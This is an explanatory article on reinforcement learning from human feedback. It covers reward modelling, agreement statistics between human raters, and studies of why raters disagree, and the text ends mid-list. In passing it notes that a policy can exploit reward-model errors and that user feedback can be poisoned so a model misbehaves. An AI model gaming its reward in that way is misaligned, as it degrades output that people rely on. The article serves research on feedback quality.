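# Disagreement in human feedback for reinforcement learning, and manual assessment of responses as a check

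## How human feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly, and then on examples of good answers. Neither step covers everything people want from an answer, and nobody has a formula for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. But people can choose the better of two answers, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers therefore collect many such choices, use them to train a second model that scores answers, and train the language model to earn high scores.

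Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of learning from human feedback to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard form of the method in 2017, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model of 2022. Anyone deciding whether feedback is fit for training is judging whether people's choices show what they want, and needs to know how training uses each choice.

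### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater, the person whose judgement goes into the training data, preferred GPT-4's answer. The record of this choice is called a pairwise comparison, and it consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark on the preferred one. An ordinary RLHF run would produce the same kind of record, except that both responses would come from the model in training.

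The next step is to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final output layer and putting in its place a layer that outputs one number. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the scores have to come from the choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, after a statistical paper of 1952:

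P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would change none of them. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

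Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices in the data come out as likely as possible. For each comparison the training loss is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser) = log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. Suppose the reward model puts the Ramaphosa answer 2 points ahead. The loss on that comparison is then about 0.13. If the model puts it 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction to the parameters is correspondingly larger. After enough comparisons the reward model can score responses that no rater has seen, which is the purpose of building it.

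The language model in training is called the policy. It writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for years most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only an imperfect copy of the raters' judgement and the policy can find responses that exploit its errors. Casper and colleagues note that without a restraint, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

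maximise the average of r(x, y) − b × KL(policy, starting policy)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and b is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions. It is computed by dividing the probability the policy now gives each response by the probability the starting policy gave it, then averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the policy has not changed.

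This objective has an exact solution:

policy(y given x) is proportional to starting policy(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / b)

If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2 points, the higher-scoring one ends up about 7 times as likely as the other when b = 1, about 55 times as likely when b = 0.5, and about 1.6 times as likely when b = 4. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it shows why faults in the feedback matter so much. An error in the score also goes into the exponent, where a light penalty magnifies it.

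Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to express a response's score as b times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

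### The assumption of one set of preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula includes a score for each response but no term for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it therefore assumes that every rater follows the same preference mechanism. Under this assumption, all raters share one set of scores, and choosing the lower-scoring response is a random error that becomes less likely as the gap between the scores widens.

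Suppose ten raters compare the same two responses and seven choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is log(7/3), or about 0.85. That gap may accurately describe ten people who all lean slightly towards A and who would, on another day, split seven to three with different people in the minority. The formula gives the same gap if seven people firmly prefer A, three firmly prefer B, and all ten would make the same choice every time. A single round of choices cannot distinguish these cases.

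A common extension multiplies the gap between the two responses' scores by a reliability number for each rater, so that a careful rater's choices follow the scores more closely than a careless one's. This relaxes the assumption that raters are equally reliable, but not the assumption that they all rank the responses the same way. DPO relies on the same assumption because it uses the same formula. In practice, raters differ in expertise, attention and values, so the assumption often fails, and the score then tends to reflect the majority's preference.

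### Where the judgements come from

Most accounts of RLHF assume paid raters. The developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides what they see. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, so some of the agreement in such a dataset comes from hiring. The group was also narrow in nationality and age. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34. Firms often pay raters per example, which rewards rushing.

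Paid raters mostly give comparisons, which don't show how strongly they prefer one response to another. Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example. A rater always values type A responses at 1. The same rater values type B responses at 10 when they recognise their merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B has an average value of 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Ratings on a scale would capture the difference, but people find it hard to put a number on quality, and ratings vary more between raters than comparisons do and shift with the order of the examples. Corrections and written comments contain even more information, but corrections take more effort and comments are hard to turn into a score.

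Users with real questions can react to responses in the product itself with a thumbs-up, a heart or a thumbs-down. They know what they wanted, while a paid rater has to guess. But only some users click, nobody has told them what the button should mean, and each click rates a single response without comparing it to another. Casper and colleagues add that data drawn freely from product users can be biased, or even poisoned by someone who wants the model to misbehave.

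Most users never click at all, but they may rephrase the request, correct the answer or leave. Developers can treat such behaviour as implicit feedback, which is available for far more conversations than clicks are. It is hard to interpret, because someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they came for or may have given up.

The remaining source is an automatic judge, a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, the best-known early example, a model criticised and revised its own responses using a list of principles, and an AI evaluator then chose between pairs of responses to produce labels for further training. Liu and colleagues describe this statistically as replacing the probability that a person would prefer response A with the probability that a model would. The quality of the labels then depends on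 how closely the second probability matches the first. They report results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but a judge's biases and overconfidence carry over to any model trained on its labels.

### What manual assessment adds

Choices, clicks and departures don't come with reasons. The rater in the PRISM example may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious. The reward model will assign reward to whichever features best predict the choices across the dataset, including length if it predicts them well. Liu and colleagues list excessive wordiness among the faults of trained policies whose responses score well but that people judge poorly.

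In manual assessment, assessors examine a sample of responses in detail, following a written protocol and recording specific faults and the reasons for their verdicts. An assessor looking at the two answers about South Africa's president would note that the first names a former president and that the second names the right one but adds an unrequested caveat. With notes like these, a developer can check what affects the cheaper signals, such as whether thumbs-up clicks fall when an answer is false, or whether an automatic judge penalizes an error less when the response is well formatted.

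Manual assessment is slow, so it can cover only a small part of the data, and assessors make mistakes too. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Manual labels are a better-documented form of human judgement, but a developer has to test them like any other form.

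### Human preferences beside other rewards

In the later stages of training, developers now use RLHF alongside methods that need no human rater. For mathematics and programming, they use rewards that a computer can check by comparing an answer with a known solution or running tests on the code. For open-ended tasks, some use rubrics. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them, rubrics break quality down into explicit criteria for an automatic judge to assess, then combine the results into one number. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because these rewards apply only where correctness can be tested and don't cover qualities such as helpfulness, tone and style.

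Nvidia's reports on its Nemotron models show this division. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage uses checkable rewards across tasks from mathematics to office work. Nvidia then trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and transferred their skills to the final one. The teacher for chat went through several rounds of RLHF. The teacher for instruction-following and factual accuracy trained mainly on checkable rewards, but Nvidia mixed in RLHF data to keep its responses helpful and in line with human preferences. For a related model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the RLHF data as HelpSteer3 (a set of human preference judgements), part of a collection of 140,000 human preferences from the public comparison site LMArena, and some synthetic safety data.

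Nvidia now uses generative reward models, which write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models. But Nvidia trains them to reproduce a "ground-truth" ranking and helpfulness scores, so training still assigns one right answer to a comparison on which people would disagree.

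The name of a training method doesn't reliably show whether people supplied the preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a stage of DPO in which the preferred responses are those that reached the correct outcome. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the post-training of the closed Gemini 3 Pro family, and Google also trains models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. Its cloud customers can tune Gemini on their own pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends this for subjective preferences that are hard to define with specific labels. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it.

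Anthropic puts more weight on written rules of behaviour. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and conduct the company intends for its Claude models and give the document a crucial role in training. The training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) released in September, may still include users' feedback and bug reports. However, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a list of principles does not determine how to weigh one against another, and that different language models can interpret the same principles differently when they act as judges. Two judges using the same principles can therefore disagree about a response, much as two human raters do.

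## Measuring how far raters agree with each other and with themselves

To distinguish lasting differences between raters from choices that a rater would reverse a week later, a developer has to pay for some repeat judgements of the same responses, both from different raters and from the same rater on different days.

### Planning the overlap and the repeats

Developers often buy only one judgement per comparison, to get the most comparisons for their money. OpenAI usually did so in its early project on summarising Reddit posts, but about 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The team used this overlap as a crude measure of quality and showed raters the cases on which they disagreed. Most batches also included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often raters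 preferred the human summaries would have suggested that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

Raters must judge enough of the same items for the agreement percentage to be reliable. With 100 shared pairs, a measured agreement of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points; with 400 pairs, it is about 4. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters each judged ten items of their own and two that everyone judged. Two shared items can reveal that a rater has misread the instructions, but they are too few to give a reliable agreement percentage.

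The pairs used to measure agreement should also be a random sample of the whole batch, because agreement depends heavily on which pairs are compared. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a baseline model and the other from a person. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so raters need to answer separately for the agreement rate to be meaningful.

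To measure how far raters agree with themselves, the same rater judges some items again after a few days, without seeing the earlier answer or being told which items are repeats. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, a dataset of how people want robots to behave, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) had each of ten participants judge 20 scenarios twice, without marking the repeats. They then gave more weight to participants who agreed with themselves. This weighting is risky in a pairwise comparison, because a rater who always picked the response on the left would look perfectly consistent.

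Swapping the two responses shows whether a rater tends to favour one because of its position. A developer can randomise the order of responses in the first round of comparisons, then repeat half of the repeated comparisons in their original order and half in reverse. If a rater picks the same response in 80% of the unreversed repeats and 70% of the reversed ones, the ten-point gap estimates the effect of position.

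Raters also need a way to say that two responses are equally good. Otherwise an indifferent rater has to guess, and the guess looks like a preference. Raters who can't follow the code or check the medical claim need a separate "cannot judge" option, which the analysis should treat as missing data. Anyone reporting an agreement rate should say how they counted ties. When OpenAI's summarisation team measured agreement between raters and researchers, it left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

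Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more raters, it is the average over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would occur even if people answered at random. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, and on one task one of the paper's authors and a hired rater agreed 44% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement, so 44% is about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement. With only two options, the equivalent figure would be 63%.

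Cohen's kappa expresses agreement as a fraction of that distance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chose each answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose A on 45 and both choose B on 27, and the other 28 are disagreements, 14 each way. Raw agreement is 72%. Each rater chose A 59 times and B 41 times, so if they had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have chosen A on 0.59 × 0.59 = 35% of pairs and both chosen B on 0.41 × 0.41 = 17%. Chance agreement is therefore about 52%, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

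Kappa can be low for harm labels even when raters usually agree, because most responses are safe. Suppose two raters label 100 responses. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are harmful, and disagree on the other 8, with each rater calling 4 of those safe. Raw agreement is 92%. But each rater used "safe" 94 times, so they would agree 89% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.29. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time with a kappa of exactly zero.

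For this reason *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) records raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Another remedy is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls as one answer becomes rarer. On the harm example it is 0.91, so the same labels can look excellent or poor depending on the statistic. A developer who wants to train a harm detector should look at the harmful labels directly. Each rater used that label six times, and the other rater agreed on only two of the six, a problem that the low kappa correctly reflects.

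### More than two raters, and graded scores

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who each give one label per item. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and an average weighted kappa of 0.59, both after pooling several aspects of quality. The paper notes that pooling raises the figure above the average for the separate aspects. If everyone scores one aspect high and another low, some of the measured agreement comes from that difference between aspects rather than from agreement about the answers. Ordinary kappa does not fit when raters can tick several faults on one response. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) offers a framework for that case, which also treats an empty box as information.

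Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with gaps in the data, so it suits a shared pool in which not everyone judged every item. It is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The analyst chooses how to measure the size of a disagreement. For categories, any difference counts as 1. For numerical grades, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4. On the 100 pairs above, alpha is 0.42, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

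For numerical ratings, researchers can also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. If one rater always scored a point lower than another, their ordinary correlation would be perfect, but the versions of the ICC that measure absolute agreement would count that point as error.

An ICC can describe one person's ratings or the average of a panel, and the two values can differ widely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had people with a degree in the relevant subject grade search results. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff regards as reliable, while the ICC for panel averages was 0.802. The standard formula for the reliability of an average explains the gap. If one rating has reliability r, the average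 of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which comes to 0.80 for three raters at 0.571. Only a developer who trains on panel averages, rather than single labels, can cite the higher figure.

*BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion labels in 28 languages, likewise notes that having more raters per item makes the combined label more repeatable but does not make the raters agree more. If 60% of a population prefer A to B, two random people will agree only 52% of the time, yet two large samples will both show about 60% support for A. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, split its human judgements into random halves and found that the overall preferences in the halves matched with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. It warns that these figures are not a ceiling on human performance. They also give little indication of how often two individuals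 agreed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine people rated 300 responses and individuals did agree closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between two people's ratings. The ICC for the average of all nine was 0.996.

### Agreement rates, early and recent

Casper and colleagues give agreement rates of 63% to 77% for three early training projects, but this range mixes two kinds of comparison. The 63%, from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is how often the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports how often raters agreed with each other. Its training raters, who had passed a screening test, agreed slightly less often than a separate group who had not,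 so screening cannot account for all of the agreement in that project.

Recent work covers a wider range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asked experts to compare long research reports. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in conversation. The raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) rejudged comparisons from an existing preference dataset, so their choices can be compared with the original labels.

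| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | 72% between raters; 77% with researchers, on a subset | not given |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Responses to instructions | 73% for training raters; 77% for the unscreened group | not given |
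| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Better of two chat responses | 63% with researchers | not given |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Existing preference pairs | 59% with original labels | alpha 0.25 between the new raters |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Better of two research reports | 71% | Cohen's kappa 0.41 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Single search results; agreement is on which of two lists each person's grades favoured | 72% | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
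| *AttuneBench* | Preferred response in an emotional conversation | 58% | Cohen's kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *PairPref* | Whether a known preference applies to a situation | 99% | Cohen's kappa 0.985 |

Most of these figures are ordinary for preferences, though they would be alarming for a task with a correct answer, such as spotting a spelling mistake. The kind of material explains much of the spread. In the research-report study, agreement was highest on law (a kappa of 0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35). The researchers had also removed the obviously weak reports beforehand, which left the experts with harder comparisons. Low agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the raters were careless, and easy pairs may account for high agreement.

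### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it scores the rater's preferred response higher. If the labels contain errors, even a perfect model will fall short of 100%. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, each rater finds it with probability p, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

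agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the probability that a rater is right, gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For 72% agreement, p is about 0.83. Each rater is right more often than the two agree, because a mistake by either one usually makes them disagree. A perfect model would match a single rater's labels about 83% of the time, and a model that was right on 90% of comparisons would match them about 77% of the time.

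Combining labels raises the limit. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three raters is right 92% of the time. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is a rough check on the formula, which predicts 78% if the researchers were themselves right 83% of the time.

But the same numbers would appear if nobody had made a mistake. If 83% of people always preferred one response in each pair and 17% always preferred the other, two randomly chosen people would again agree 72% of the time. The formula would count the 17% as errors, although they reported their preferences correctly. A reward model that isn't given the rater's identity could still match only 83% of the labels, by always predicting the majority's choice. With the rater's identity, it could in principle match them all.

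Disagreement may also be concentrated in some of the pairs. If raters all agree on 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, overall agreement is again 72%, but the best possible score without knowing the rater is now also 72%. So when agreement is 72%, this limit can be anywhere from 72% to 83%. Shared mistakes make the calculation even less reliable, because two raters who believe the same confident falsehood agree, and the formula counts both as right.

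The agreement rate between raters is easily mistaken for the highest accuracy a model can reach on their labels. The research-report study calls its 71.4% pairwise agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. But its labels were majority votes, generally of three experts, so the limit could be as low as 71%, if all the disagreement is on pairs that divide experts evenly, or as high as 92%, if it comes from independent mistakes spread evenly over all pairs. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much the model could still improve.

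A model can also agree with the average human rating more closely than individual raters do. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants. Agreement between one worker and the mean of the others averaged an alpha of 0.320, while agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the human mean was 0.583.

### Asking the same person again

Having raters judge the same pairs again distinguishes some of these possibilities. If raters agree with each other on 72% of pairs but with themselves on 95%, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people (heterogeneity). If they also agree with themselves on only 72%, inconsistency could account for all of the disagreement.

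*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) contains the most direct recent test of whether raters agree with themselves about chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same queries and answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They stayed on the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

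The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain the changes. But the sample is small, and the margin of error on the 68.0% is at least 11 points either way. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The remaining 32% may include people who moved to "about the same" as well as those who reversed their preference.

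Because the slight preferences were less stable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the clear ones. It predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement. The earlier arithmetic roughly applies here too. If each person had a settled preference and occasionally chose against it, a perfect predictor would match about 85% of their choices at 73.9% self-agreement. The model may therefore be about 12 points below its limit rather than 1.

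*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) measured both kinds of agreement on one image-rating task. Different people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.673. When people rated images again five months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.788. People agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with each other, so a fair part of the disagreement between them was variation within each person's ratings.

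Asking raters to judge the same items again costs money, and tired or careless raters can make preferences look less stable than they are. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a cheaper check that needs no second session. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The check works poorly when ties are not allowed, because someone choosing at random would pass it 75% of the time, compared with 48% when ties are allowed. It also assumes that raters apply the same criterion throughout. A rater asked about overall quality might choose A for its accuracy in one comparison and C for its tone in the next, and so fail the check without making a mistake.

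Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that widely used feedback datasets seldom include any repeats. They argue that even a small repeated subset would be informative, but that it would not show whether raters interpret the question the same way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently and still disagree, and a repeat test will record their different interpretations as a stable difference in preference.

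## Finding out why raters disagree

Agreement rates and repeat judgements show how much raters disagree and whether their differences last, but the right remedy depends on why they disagree. MultiPref, a public set of preference judgements, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Suppose two raters choose the long answer and two choose the short one.

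When raters disagree about two answers to a prompt about a gift, one of them may have clicked the wrong button, and a second look would correct the label. The prompt doesn't say who the gift is for, so the raters may have pictured different people, and a more specific prompt might lead them to agree. They may like answers of different lengths, and then rating more carefully won't make them agree. If one rater takes "better" to mean more informative and another takes it to mean quicker to use, the developer needs to write clearer instructions. A rater who doesn't care about either answer may have picked one because the form required it, so a reward model has no preference to learn from that choice.

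Two studies try to sort real disagreements by cause. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs on which raters disagreed with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people whose own ratings conflicted.

### What divides raters on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets made up mostly of requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and marked their preference as significant or slight, or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, treating a gap of 1 as slight and a gap of 2 or more as significant.

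A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Three slight preferences for A and one for B would not count, but the pair would qualify if any of those four preferences were significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, there were significant preferences on both sides. Much of this disagreement is missing from the original public version of HelpSteer2 because its creators had removed the pairs with high disagreement.

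These percentages don't rule out simple mistakes. If every pair had one right answer and each rater missed it 17% of the time, two raters would agree on about 72% of pairs, and four raters would fail to be unanimous on about 52%. Evidence of other causes has to come from the pairs themselves. The researchers studied 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
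|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
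| Comply versus refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse versus refuse | Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one underspecified task, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier research had found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers, but individuals often disagreed about the right length.

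Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their method can't fully establish the second claim, because the "Errors" category in their table covers mistakes in the responses, and no category covers raters who misread an answer or clicked carelessly. Many pairs that raters agree on must also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused a disagreement. Labelling agreed pairs in the same way would show whether these features are more common in disputed ones.

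Three of the researchers also independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. When the whole set of causes had to match, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, set up to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. People can therefore apply the list with moderate consistency, but reasonable readers will often assign different causes to the same dispute. The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

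A developer can use the list to choose what to test. If length seems to divide raters, an editor can shorten the longer response without removing any facts and ask the same raters to compare the pair again. If the prompt is unclear, the developer can add the missing detail, such as who will wear the necklace. If raters still disagree, the suspected cause was probably wrong or only part of the explanation.

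### How reward models and automatic judges treat disputes

Ideally, a reward model would give the two responses in a disputed pair closer scores than those in a pair that everyone judged the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using the majority's choice for some and every rater's label separately for others. They tested each model on 500 pairs that were not in its training data.

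The models still gave clearly different scores to the two responses in disputed pairs. One model, trained to predict average helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, scored the responses 1.22 points apart on disputed pairs, about midway between the gaps on agreed pairs (1.57) and on pairs that most raters considered a tie (0.86). On sharply disputed pairs the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap on agreed pairs.

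The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify sharply disputed pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random pair without such a dispute. Guessing would give 0.5. All the single-score models, including two large public reward models, scored between 0.400 and 0.494. A small gap therefore did not predict a dispute, even when training included the dissenting labels.

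An automatic judge behaved similarly. With a widely used prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it picked a winner in 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, although it picked a winner in 65.0% of the sharply disputed pairs. If three of four raters prefer A, picking A is sensible when the developer wants to know which response most people would prefer, but it doesn't show whether people agree.

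The judge also favoured particular policies. When one response complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, a response that encouraged the user to seek professional help usually beat one that didn't. On unclear prompts, answers that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for answers that asked for clarification. If a developer deliberately trained a model to ask for clarification, this judge would score it lower.

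The proposed fix is to have the reward model predict a range of opinions instead of a single score. For each response it predicts a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. The difference between raters' scores for A and B then follows a normal distribution:

mean of the difference = μ_A − μ_B

variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between raters' opinions of the two responses, which training estimates from the share of ties. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. Negative differences count as preferences for B, with the same limits. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each label matches the share among the raters.

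Suppose the means are 1 point apart and ρ is zero. If both spreads are 0.3, the model predicts that almost nobody prefers B. If both are 1, it predicts that about 14% do. An ordinary reward model would give only the 1-point gap in both cases.

The new models chose the preferred response about as often as ordinary ones. On MultiPref their accuracy was 66.4%, against 66.3% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Their AUROC for finding disputes was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at choosing the preferred response. Even 0.648 is modest, because it means the model scores a random disputed pair as less divisive than a random undisputed one about a third of the time. The method is therefore better suited to choosing pairs for closer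 inspection than to deleting them automatically.

Zhang and colleagues used their model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive and found 21 disputes over whether to comply and 8 unclear tasks. WildBench's automatic judge preferred the complying response in all 21 disputes, and marked down requests for clarification in five of the six cases where a model made one. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, since a low score may reflect a deliberate policy rather than a weakness.

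### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that each rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that developers should check this first. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Later experiments found that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change survey results.

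They divide raters' answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but responds because the task requires an answer. A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change the answer. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the process, such as a rater not reading the response or misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference reflects the rater's tastes or values, though it may not be fully formed.

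To distinguish these types, they propose asking for the same judgement under different conditions:

- Repeating an item after some time can reveal non-attitudes.
- Rewording an item without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences.
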